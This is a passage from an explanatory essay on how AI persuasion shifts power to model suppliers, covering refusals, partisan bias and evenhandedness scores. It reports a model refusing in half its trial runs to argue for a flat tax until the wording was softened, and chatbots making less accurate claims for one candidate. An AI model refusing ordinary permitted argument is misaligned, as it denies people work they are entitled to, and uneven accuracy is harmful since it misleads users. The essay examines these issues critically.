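Hackenburg and colleagues argue that giving rival persuaders equal access to the best AI could transfer power to the companies that build and control the models. When people do the persuading, a campaign with better speakers has an advantage. If both campaigns use the same AI, that advantage largely disappears, and the result depends more on which positions the model will argue for. The company that supplies the model decides this, so it could influence every contest between its customers.

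This happened on a small scale while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were preparing their experiment. One of their stances favored a flat tax rate, "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused to argue for it in five of ten trial runs. After the researchers softened the wording slightly, the model argued for it every time. A flat tax is an ordinary political position, and a campaign for one would have been at a disadvantage against opponents whose chatbot never refused.

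Developers can also unintentionally give one side an advantage, even when their models don't refuse requests. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots with equivalent instructions made less accurate claims when arguing for one candidate than for the other. Users would have trouble noticing this because each normally hears only one side.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the opposite possibility, in which cheap AI helps small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), the psychologist Tom Stafford offers two other reasons for optimism: persuasion that depends on facts can only go as far as what a persuader can reasonably claim about the world, and people can decline to listen. The evidence supports the second reason more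 than the first, because few people accept invitations to political conversations with AI, but those who do seldom notice invented facts.

A supplier's power also depends on how easily customers can switch. If one company refuses to argue for a flat tax, the campaign can use another company's model or an open one. This lets manipulators get around good rules, but it also helps correctors avoid bad ones. If there were only one or two suppliers, refusals would be more effective against manipulators, but the suppliers' mistakes would be harder to avoid.

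### Whose idea of truth

A developer that forbids its models to argue for falsehoods has to decide what is false. If a company had trained its models in 2020 to refuse to argue that the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, it would have appeared to correct misinformation while suppressing one side of a question on which experts still disagree. Such an error can also spread widely. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications depending on a few models share the same flaws, whereas a mistaken canvasser misleads only the people that canvasser meets.

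The error could also be partisan. Bernard notes that the American right has accused AI companies of building models biased against conservative views. An owner with political aims could bias a model deliberately, and the public would have little way of checking because the training and many of the instructions are private.

Companies try to answer such accusations by measuring how evenly their models treat opposing views. Anthropic reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6 on a test that penalizes, for example, defending one position at length and giving its rival a single sentence. Equal treatment suits a question about tax rates, but it would mislead people about whether vaccines cause autism, because the evidence is not evenly divided. Someone at the company still has to decide which questions call for equal treatment. Bernard also points out that OpenAI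 and Anthropic count a refusal to discuss some political topics as a sign of bias, so a company can improve its score by refusing less.

Rules about what evidence a model may use give a developer less discretion than rules about which conclusions it may defend. An instruction to be accurate lets the model argue for either side and holds both to the same standard, so a campaign for an unpopular position can still use whatever facts support it. The model can still palter, which means misleading people with true statements, and someone must still judge which facts are true. But an outsider can check a disputed statistic more easily than a developer's decision that a position is too false to defend.
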